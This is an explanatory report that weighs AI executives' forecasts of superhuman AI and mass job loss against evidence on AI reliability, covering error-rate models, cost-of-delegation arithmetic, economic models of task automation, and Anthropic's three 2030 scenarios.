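# Does evidence on AI reliability support predictions of imminent superhuman AI and mass job loss?

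## What AI company leaders have predicted

Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, the leaders of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly predicted how capable their systems will become and how they will affect employment. The most widely repeated predictions come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have also made statements, only a few of them with dates.

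Headlines tend to combine four claims. The first two are that AI will become superhuman, meaning that it will match or exceed top human experts in nearly every intellectual field, and that this will happen by a certain date. The other two are that many people will lose their work to AI, and that this too will happen by a certain date. A person can accept some of these claims without accepting all of them. AI could outperform every expert by 2028 and leave employment roughly unchanged, because firms adopted it slowly or because cheaper work attracted more buyers. It could also put many clerks out of work without coming close to superhuman ability.

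Five terms help distinguish the claims, and the example of a bookkeeper who pays forty suppliers a month at a small firm can illustrate them. An AI system has the *capability* for that part of her job if, on its best attempt, it can read the invoices and prepare the right payments. *Reliability* is whether, over the following year, it gets the payments right every month, copes when a supplier changes its invoice layout, and stops to ask when it cannot read a figure. *Augmentation* means the bookkeeper uses the system, checks the payments and takes responsibility for them. *Automation* means the system pays the suppliers without close supervision. *Displacement* occurs when the firm dismisses her because the software does the work, or does not replace her when she retires. Automating the invoices need not displace her, since she may also chase debts and deal with the tax office. A firm with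 two bookkeepers might also let one go after software halves their work without fully automating any task.

### The wording and the deadlines

In an interview with Axios on 28 May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Both figures are the reporters' paraphrase. Amodei is quoted directly describing a possible future with a cure for cancer, 10% annual growth and a balanced budget in which "20% of people don't have jobs". Companies at the time used AI mainly for augmentation, but he expected them to shift towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". The reporters added that firms would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and then replace people with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step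 tasks using tools such as a browser or files.

The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the forecast Suleyman gave the Financial Times in February 2026. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. He was predicting human-level performance, which is a lower bar than superhuman, and the automation of tasks, which are only parts of jobs. Fortune (2026) blurred the distinction between tasks and jobs when it described his timeline as 18 months until law and business graduates were "out of luck".

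The other leaders' statements are less specific. Hindustan Times' *The AI Exec Who Isn't Trying to Become God*, a column from mid-2025, collects remarks by Altman and Musk that describe a transformation already under way, so the remarks can't be tested against a date. Hassabis closed Google's 2026 developer conference with a remark about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow. The interviewer quotes it in Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, a June 2026 podcast from The Verge. Huang told the Milken Institute that AI creates work, according to Punto Informatico's *Suleyman di Microsoft ritratta*, an Italian report from the same month. The table also includes two statements that amend earlier ones. Suleyman made his on the Decoder podcast, and Altman's, from 26 May 2026, comes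 from Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Claim about | Deadline, and where it stands in October 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | Ability | "Probably in 2025"; passed | Axios |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% (paraphrase) | Jobs | One to five years, so May 2026 to May 2030; running | Axios |
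| Altman, mid-2025 | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | Ability | None | Hindustan Times |
| Musk, mid-2025 | "the intelligence big bang" | Ability | None | Hindustan Times |
| Suleyman, mid-2025 | Artificial general intelligence "sometime in the next 10 years" | Ability | About 2035; open | Hindustan Times |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", most of them "fully automated" | Ability and automation | 12 to 18 months, so February to August 2027; open | The Decoder |
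| Hassabis, 2026 | "the foothills of the singularity" | Ability | None | Decoder |
| Altman, May 2026 | No global "jobs apocalypse" | Jobs | None | Reuters |
| Suleyman, June 2026 | "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs." | Jobs | None | Decoder |
| Huang, 2026 | AI creates work (paraphrase) | Jobs | None | Punto Informatico |

Only Zuckerberg's deadline has fully passed, and how accurate he was depends on which claim one checks. Coding tools have improved greatly. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of the dispute for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have automated almost all of their coding. But Axios had taken Zuckerberg to mean that companies would soon not need mid-level coders, and early signs suggest otherwise. Software engineering vacancies on Indeed were more than 18% higher in May 2026 than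 a year earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*.

Amodei's range of one to five years is so wide that his prediction can hardly be proved wrong before 2030, though evidence from 2026 can count against the fast end of it. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay on X that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described a sharp tension between this and the warnings of Amodei, his chief executive. The tension is real if Amodei meant one year, but McCrory's finding is little evidence either way if he meant five. Suleyman's prediction is harder to meet, because its deadline falls within the next ten months.

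### What the speakers revised

Altman was the first to revise his predictions about jobs. Speaking by video link to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, he said that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". CommBank's *We try to think out loud* (2026) quotes him describing OpenAI's record as "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". On jobs, TechCentral quotes him as saying, "my intuitions were just off". He did not retract his predictions about what AI would be able to do. However, he was assessing his own company's record, and the favorable part of his assessment concerns the technology it sells.

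Suleyman revised his prediction on the Decoder podcast in June, when the interviewer read the February sentence back to him and asked whether the timeline still stood. He answered that labour economists have long distinguished a job from the tasks that make it up. He said AI will do more and more tasks, such as sending an email or putting together slides, and people will spend the time they save on creative work and judgement. The interviewer objected that his February sentence named whole professions and did not distinguish them from tasks. Windows Central interpreted the answer as a retreat in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*.

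Suleyman is right that he said "tasks". But the interviewer has a point, because a profession in which software does most of the tasks unattended is unlikely to employ the same number of people on the same terms. Punto Informatico suggests that once AI does about 70% of the activities in a job, the remaining 30% rarely justifies the old headcount, though it gives no evidence for those figures. On the other side, Tawil argues that the tasks in a job are seldom so easy to separate. A financial manager who has AI build a financial model but keeps the investment decision may still want to work through the model herself to see what it assumes, or to have an analyst who can explain the first draft and argue about the investment.

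Suleyman's predictions about job loss became milder, but his predictions about AI's abilities became stronger. In mid-2025 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can perform any cognitive task a person can, within the next ten years. By June 2026 he thought superintelligence was "just around the corner". In October he posted on X an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will replace only about 5% of what humans do over a decade. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* makes clear that he was introducing a Microsoft AI magazine and outlining Acemoglu's argument, though Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?* presents the estimate as Suleyman's latest view. The sentence about 5% is nearly identical to one Acemoglu published in December 2024, in Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*. Suleyman has therefore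 promoted the estimate without quite adopting it as his own forecast.

Amodei repeated his warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and argued that past experience is a poor guide. In Tawil's summary, many earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as loading raw materials or minding the machine. AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and keeps improving in areas where it was weak. Tawil also quotes Amodei as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. The Decoder reports that he expects AI to be better than humans in many areas within one to two years, with the labour market adjusting after a delay. In the same week as Altman's concession, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference of "a real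 possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", but gave no date.

### What the speakers know and what they stand to gain

All of these men lead companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. Acemoglu complains that developers benefit from the impression that breakthroughs are imminent, because it increases demand and attracts investors. The circumstances of two of the forecasts partly support him. Amodei gave his warning after a day on stage promoting Claude's coding ability. TechSpot reports that Suleyman, in the interview where he made the 18-month forecast, also spoke of "professional-grade AGI" and of Microsoft's hope of winning a large share of the enterprise market. A forecast that software will soon do paralegals' work is alarming to a law firm, but it also gives the firm a reason to buy the software.

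Microsoft and OpenAI also had a contract at stake. Their agreement gave OpenAI new freedoms from Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, once it reached AGI, and in mid-2025 the two companies were renegotiating it. At the time, Altman was announcing that the takeoff had started, while Suleyman, at Microsoft, was talking about ten years. A new contract in October 2025 freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence on its own. Eight months later Suleyman, who had been hiring a team to do that, thought superintelligence was near. These statements fit each company's interests, but they are also consistent with both men being sincere, since the models improved a good deal between the two dates.

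Some evidence suggests that these leaders believe their own predictions. Hassabis pitched the same idea to venture capitalists in 2010, when it was a poor sales pitch. McDowell (2026) quotes his plan as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else", and his recollection that people "were quite confused". Amodei accompanied his warning with a suggested "token tax", which would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models for the government to redistribute. He said this was plainly against his own economic interest. He tells critics who call the warnings hype to ask what happens if the warnings are right.

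AI executives can also benefit from reassuring the public. The Decoder's interviewer suggested to Suleyman that the industry had promised to replace all jobs, used that promise to ask for enormous resources, met political resistance and then changed its tone. Punto Informatico goes further, arguing that executives retract a message when it frightens too many people, whether or not it was wrong. Suleyman denied changing his mind and pointed to a book of warnings he had written three years before. This doesn't settle who is right, but it means that the common practice of discounting frightening forecasts as marketing while taking reassuring ones at face value is unjustified.

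AI company leaders do have inside knowledge, mostly about what models can do. They see results from models before the public does, and Axios reports that other leading executives voice the same fears about jobs in private. Suleyman based his confidence on the gains from added computation. Over 15 years, he said, developers have multiplied the computation behind essentially one general-purpose design about a trillionfold, and performance on text, images, audio and code has risen by a fairly steady amount with each tenfold increase. He expects further increases to help models match people on many more tasks. He said that for progress to compound, models would also have to make new discoveries and help improve themselves, but he left open whether they would.

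That knowledge is of limited use for prediction, for two reasons. First, insiders have misjudged AI's abilities before. Acemoglu recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Second, claims of "human-level" AI can rest on weak measurement. Suleyman told the podcast that AI had reached that level in conversation. When the interviewer asked how he measured it, he cited a daily briefing from his AI assistant that was better than his chief of staff's, and the many millions of people who use chatbots for advice. The briefing is good evidence of capability, but it doesn't show how often the assistant misses an important email. Altman's scorecard reflects the fact that leaders have even less of an advantage in predicting what will happen to jobs, since training a model doesn't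 reveal how fast a hospital or an insurer will reorganise.

### Three camps

Tawil sorts the wider debate into three groups. One group, which he calls the *alarmed*, includes Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, and expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. Their argument depends on three premises: that AI will become able to do the great majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, that employers will then prefer it and lay people off, and that new work will not replace the old. Only the first premise is about AI itself, but the argument for mass unemployment fails if any of the three is false.

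The *patient* group, which includes Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects the change to take several decades. Its members think current models are not reliable enough, and not capable enough because they cannot learn on the job as a new employee does. They also expect adoption to take time, because firms must rebuild workflows, untangle old data systems and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology", a term that allows for very large effects in the end.

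The *excited* expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Tawil's examples are the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who trust markets to bring this about, and the economist David Autor, who thinks it is possible if institutions steer towards it. They rely on jobs shifting towards tasks that AI cannot do, cheaper services freeing up money for other human work, and new kinds of business appearing. The outcome depends largely on how much demand grows as prices fall. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and software is almost unlimited. In farming, by contrast, productivity grew faster than demand until employment collapsed.

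In April 2026, Tawil listed Altman and Suleyman among the alarmed, but within two months both had publicly backed away from the predictions about jobs. Their forecasts about AI's abilities would still place them in that camp, which suggests that the camps mix two questions that people can answer separately. Tawil's diagram does include two questions. The first is when AI will complete many work tasks *reliably*, and he has the alarmed answering "within 5–10 years", much later than Suleyman's 18 months. Independent forecasters generally predict later dates still.

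### The argument from unreliability

In their main argument, the sceptics accept that models can do impressive professional work and are getting better at it, but deny that this is enough to replace the professional. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Tawil quotes, count a system as reliable if it behaves consistently from one run to the next, keeps working when conditions change slightly, fails in predictable ways and stays within safety limits. By their measurements, "nearly two years of rapid capability progress have produced only modest reliability gains", and OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier.

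Unpredictable errors can protect jobs because someone still has to check the work. Suppose a system drafts legal briefs and gets 99 in 100 right. The other brief cites a case that does not exist, a confident fabrication that researchers call a hallucination, and a court may throw it out. Since nobody knows in advance which brief is wrong, a lawyer has to check all hundred. Checking a brief properly is often much like writing one, and in a financial model or a piece of software, a single early mistake can spoil everything built on it. The system therefore saves the lawyer a modest amount of time but does not replace them. This also holds for more capable models, as long as their remaining failures are unpredictable and serious. Tawil reports the same explanation for why self-driving cars took more than two decades to become dependable and why medical AI does well in tests but falls short in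 the clinic.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the technology, concludes that "most white collar jobs aren't going anywhere that soon" and that even the threat to junior staff is exaggerated. He also claims that fixing the unreliability will take fundamentally new ideas, not just larger models. This second claim is riskier. The argument about checking doesn't depend on it and would hold for as long as the unreliability lasted, whatever the cause. Suleyman made a version of the checking argument in his October post, eight months after he forecast full automation of most professional tasks: "Even 99% accuracy isn't enough for full automation."

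Companies can reply that people make mistakes too and employers tolerate them, so the fair comparison is between the error rates of people and AI, along with the cost of catching each kind of error. Tawil concedes this, but notes that AI's errors may be harder to spot because they differ from the ones supervisors have learned to look for. A stronger reply is that AI can displace workers without fully automating their jobs. In Tawil's example, an employer with four cashiers installs four self-service tills and keeps one person to supervise them, so three people lose their jobs. An office could do the same with junior staff if one experienced employee can check the output of several systems. Whether she can depends on the cost of checking, which varies enormously between kinds of work.

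The argument also does little to weaken the prediction of superhuman ability. A system that proves a new theorem on one attempt in twenty has still demonstrated some ability. The argument does weaken the inference that a capable system can work unsupervised, but only if its failures stay unpredictable. If a system could flag five of its hundred briefs as doubtful, and the bad one was always among them, the lawyer would need to read only those five.

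## How error rates translate into automated tasks and lost jobs

To judge the sceptics' argument from unreliability, it helps to estimate how fast small errors add up over a long task, when an employer gains by giving work to AI despite the errors, and how much work people then have left.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent needs n steps to finish a task and gets each one right with probability p. If errors at different steps are independent and a single error spoils the result, the agent finishes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would finish a 20-step task 82% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish the 100-step task 90% of the time.

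Critics of AI usually cite this formula to explain why agents fail at long tasks. It also implies that raising the success rate per step by less than one percentage point, a change few users would notice on short tasks, can turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds.

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) worked with time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on mostly technical tasks and runs AI agents on the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Ord noticed that success fell with task length roughly as if each agent had a constant hazard rate, meaning the same small risk of failing in every minute's worth of human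 work, however much of the task it had already done. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Written out, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T₅₀, where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting that chance equal to a required success rate q and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

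T(q) = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the formula gives these values:

| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | about 52 seconds |

So an employer who accepts at most one failure in a hundred could only give this agent tasks of up to about nine minutes, even though it completes ten-hour tasks half the time.

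Ord also calculated that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it needs about six doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. At the pace METR reported in 2025, a doubling every seven months, that takes about four years, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about two more. Faster doubling would shorten these lags in proportion. If the model holds and the trend continues, unreliability delays automation but doesn't prevent it. If Marcus is right that reliable AI will take fundamentally new ideas, either the trend will stall or the model is wrong.

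### Why the formula is only approximate

The model is at least partly wrong. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Agents were therefore less reliable on tasks of moderate length than the model predicts.

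Uneven difficulty could explain the gap. Suppose that half of all one-hour tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that it completes 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate at one hour is 50%, so the formula would put its 80% horizon at 19 minutes. But if each kind of task has its own constant hazard, the agent's average success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 10 minutes, a sixth of the 50% horizon. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds 41% of the time, while the formula predicts 6%. An employer most wants to know whether she can tell the easy tasks from the hard ones before she assigns them, and the average success rate doesn't show this.

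The model also fails when an agent can correct its mistakes. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, see that it crashes and repair it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. People may be better than AI agents at correcting mistakes. Ord points out that in METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant over time, their success rate would fall to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. He cautions that the human figures combine people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly on longer tasks even if nobody corrected a mistake.

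Errors can also be correlated. A system that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. Within a long task, correlation makes the chance of complete success higher than pⁿ. If an agent reads the instructions correctly 99% of the time and makes errors only when it misreads them, it completes a 100-step task 99% of the time, compared with 37% if each step had an independent 1% chance of error. But correlation also makes errors harder to catch by running the agent again, because the second run may repeat the first one's mistake. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian which found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent.

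Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In a 2026 passage that Zhao quotes, he concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao replies that METR's success curves can't support that conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even when the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs can help to separate these cases. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For five leading models in an older METR dataset, Zhao found that succeeding twice at the shorter task was easier, which points to a hazard that rises during a task. It could also mean that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty. The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in METR's newer dataset it changes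 with how METR obtained the human times.

An employer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the shape of the overall curve is what matters to her. Zhao reports that an analyst named Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's formula. The parameter equals 1 when the average hazard is constant and is lower when success falls off more slowly on long tasks. Hamilton's estimates for leading models lay between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.7, the agent with a ten-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of two hours, and its 99% horizon shrinks from nine minutes to about 85 seconds. Its chance of completing a 40-hour task rises from 6% to 16%. The correction makes AI look worse for work that must be right but better for long tasks where failure is acceptable. Any 99% horizon is an extrapolation, because METR says its data are too limited to measure horizons confidently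 at 95% or above.

### When delegation pays

An employer can save money with an AI system that sometimes makes mistakes if the total cost of using it, errors included, is lower than the cost of having a person do the work.

Let h be what it costs to have a professional do a task, a the cost of running the AI and v the cost of checking its output. The AI succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the checker catches the failure with probability d, and a professional redoes the task at cost h. When the checker misses the failure, it causes a loss of L. Delegating is cheaper on average if

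a + v + (1 − p)dh + (1 − p)(1 − d)L < h

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 to review a contract. An AI system does it for $20 and gets it right 80% of the time, and a $60 check catches 90% of its failures. Out of 100 contracts, the AI fails on 20 and the check catches 18 of those. Having the lawyer redo the 18 adds an average of $72 per contract, which brings the cost to $152. If each of the two missed failures costs the firm $5,000, they add an average of $100, for a total of $252 per contract. The firm therefore saves $148 per contract by using the AI, even though it fails one time in five. If each missed failure costs $20,000, the total is $552 and the lawyer is cheaper. The two options cost the same when each missed failure costs $12,400.

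The AI is the same in both cases. A benchmark score gives only p, and two offices using the same model on the same kind of document can reasonably make opposite decisions because they stand to lose different amounts. Better checking can also change the decision. If the loss is $20,000, a checker who caught 95% of failures for the same $60 would reduce the total to $356.

The calculation so far assumes that the lawyer never makes a mistake. If she makes one in 1% of contracts, and each costs $20,000 like the AI's, her true cost per contract is $600. The cost of delegating rises by $36 to $588, because she redoes 18 of every hundred contracts and errs in 1% of those. Delegation is cheaper again, but the $12 margin is well within the uncertainty of the inputs. The break-even loss per mistake rises from $12,400 to about $21,000. If she erred in more than about 2.4% of contracts, delegation would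 be cheaper however large the loss, because the AI and its checker would let through fewer mistakes than she would alone.

In METR's tests, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. This suggests that professionals fail far more than 1% of the time on unfamiliar problems, although a failed test attempt is not the same as a mistake that reaches a client.

The result is sensitive to the cost of checking. In the $5,000 case, delegation stops saving money once a check costs more than $208, about half the price of the review itself. The rule also uses averages, which suit a firm with thousands of small contracts better than one with a single contract that could ruin it. Correlated errors make averages a worse guide, because a system that misreads a new type of clause may misread it for every client in the same week.

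The example also reveals a weakness in the sceptics' case. When the firm delegates, it still pays for $60 of checking and $72 of rework per contract, but its total spending on human labour falls from $400 to $132, about a third of the original amount.

### Why an automated task is not a lost job

Cutting the labour needed for one task by two thirds does not necessarily cut jobs by two thirds. The number of jobs lost depends on how the task fits with the rest of the work and on how much more the firm can sell.

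The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, applies the logic of pⁿ to a firm. A failure at any step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, presents the model as the classic illustration of how automation generally complements the tasks it cannot take over. Suppose a product has ten steps, each done correctly 95% of the time. If the worker at the last step improves to 99%, the share of good products rises by 2.5 percentage points. If AI has already raised the other nine steps to 99%, the same improvement adds 3.7 points. Her improvement is then worth almost 50% more to the firm, which gives it a reason to keep her and perhaps to pay her more.

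Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this reasoning to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gans and Goldfarb find automation in such a firm arrives in lumps, because workers move the time they save to other tasks. This protects the worker at the last step only while the firm still needs a person there.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model the economy as a range of tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, while the economy also creates new tasks for people. Labour's share of income rises or falls depending on which process is faster, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) summarises the model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, which suggest that new tasks roughly kept pace with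 automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at only about half their rate from 1987 to 2017.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but saves little money. For example, delegating the contract with a $20,000 loss saves the firm $12 out of $600, which leaves almost nothing to pass on to clients or spend on other work, yet the lawyers lose two thirds of their paid time on it. A moderately unreliable AI could therefore be worse for workers than a very good one, which would at least make the economy much richer.

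Software could also more easily take over the whole job of a clerk who only enters invoices than that of the financial manager in Tawil's example, whose tasks are hard to separate. In *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, the economist Luis Garicano recommends messy jobs over tidy ones. Demirer and colleagues cite a related model by Garicano and co-authors in which separating a job's tasks has a cost. A firm will pay that cost once automation saves more than that, so messiness protects a job best when the AI saves little.

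The effect on jobs also depends on how much demand grows when prices fall, so the same technology can shrink one occupation and expand another. Suppose that AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, that labour is the only cost, and that competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. The price then halves. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it stays constant at ε, purchases grow by a factor of 2^ε, and employment is multiplied by 0.5 × 2^ε. Employment therefore falls by about 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by about 41% if it is 1.5.

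The assumptions are generous to workers because they leave out the AI's fee, the firm's other costs and any saving the firm keeps as profit. They also hold wages, hours and quality fixed, and an elasticity measured on small price changes may not hold when a price halves. In the $5,000 contract example, labour falls by 67% but the total cost falls by only 37%, from $400 to $252, because the firm also pays for the AI and for undetected errors. Even if the firm passed on the entire saving, an elasticity of 1 would leave employment at about half its old level, and keeping every job would take an elasticity of 2.4.

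Tawil gives hand-weaving in the early nineteenth century as a case where employment did collapse. After mechanised looms spread, weavers' wages fell sharply and many thousands lost their work. It is uncertain how much more legal advice or accounting people would buy if the price halved.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published a model that combines several of these mechanisms to describe the US economy up to 2030. Its authors include Anton Korinek, whom Tawil lists among the alarmed, and Peter McCrory, who had argued two months earlier that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios, which they say are not predictions, and assign them no probabilities.

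The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group, which consists of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, accounts for 62% of employment, and AI affects only its tasks. As AI takes over some of those tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers at the going wage. Wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off, and many of them have to look for work in the other group, which includes electricians and care assistants. Unemployment rises because this switch is hard. In normal times, an hour of searching outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as an hour inside it, and the two more dramatic scenarios assume that switching becomes even harder.

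| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
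| Effectiveness of searching outside one's group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

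Of the scenarios in the table, only the extreme one reaches the unemployment Amodei warns of, 10 to 20% by 2030 at the latest, and it reaches only the lower end of that range. By the model's count of tasks, AI would then be doing 30% of all the work in the economy, nearly all of it without a person, and creating no new cognitive tasks. For mid-2026, the authors estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of the work on those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. To reach 30%, that share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. In the substantial scenario, it grows more than eightfold, but unemployment stays below 5%.

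In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls sharply, but the economy is so much larger that workers' total income ends up 0.5% above what it would have been without AI. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, while wages in the other occupations rise by a third. Capital income rises by 81%.

The model does not include an error rate. It assumes whether AI automates a task or augments a worker, and firms take that as given, so the model leaves out how they decide what to delegate and what to check. If AI stays unreliable, the automation share and the productivity gains will be lower than the extreme scenario assumes. The evidence behind the automation shares is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic classifies about half of Claude chatbot use, and about three quarters of use through its programming interface, as automation because the user delegates a task and Claude carries it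 out. But someone who delegates a draft may still read every line before sending it.

The most common outside criticism concerns spending. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. In Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, the economist Servaas Storm says rapid growth and mass unemployment cannot occur together, because consumer demand would collapse. Korinek and colleagues accept that their model cannot produce a spiral in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses. They could reply that total labour income holds steady even in the extreme scenario, but that is partly circular, since wages outside the cognitive group rise by a third only if someone buys what those workers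 produce. If Storm is right, the extreme scenario's growth figure is too high and its unemployment figure may be too low. The Truthdig article also wrongly claims that all three scenarios put millions of people out of work. In the modest one, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed the model disagreed with it for different reasons. Some doubted that the affected occupations would shrink at all, some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated changes already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Today's calm labour market can't help readers choose between the scenarios, because almost all of the difference between them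 appears after 2027.

### A threshold past which checking stops

Checking protects some human work, but the protection could end abruptly. In the delegation rule, a firm gains from checking as long as the check costs less than it saves. A caught failure spares the firm the loss L but costs it h to redo the task, so checking is worthwhile while v is less than (1 − p)d(L − h). As the AI improves, failures become rarer and the right-hand side shrinks, but the checker still has to read every contract. For the contracts with a $5,000 loss, the costs change like this:

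| AI success rate | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking | Human labour in the cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $252 | $1,020 | $132 |
| 95% | $123 | $270 | $78 |
| 98% | $97 | $120 | $67 |
| 99% | $89 | $70 | None |

As the AI's success rate rises from 80% to 98%, its failures fall by nine tenths but human labour only halves. At 99%, no human labour remains except any work caused by errors that reach clients. The switch to full automation comes at a success rate of about 98.6%, so Suleyman's remark that 99% accuracy isn't enough for full automation is false for these contracts. It would be true if the loss were $20,000, which would move the switch to 99.7%, or $1 million, which would move it to 99.993%.

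Demirer and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a model of whole workflows. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, she checks only the report, which takes the same effort whether AI did one of the steps or all three. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but requires no extra check, while giving that step to a person splits the chain and may require another check. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better because it lies between two steps that AI already does. Improvements in AI change little while longer chains are too unreliable to be worthwhile. Once AI passes a certain quality, they become worthwhile and several steps can move to AI at once.

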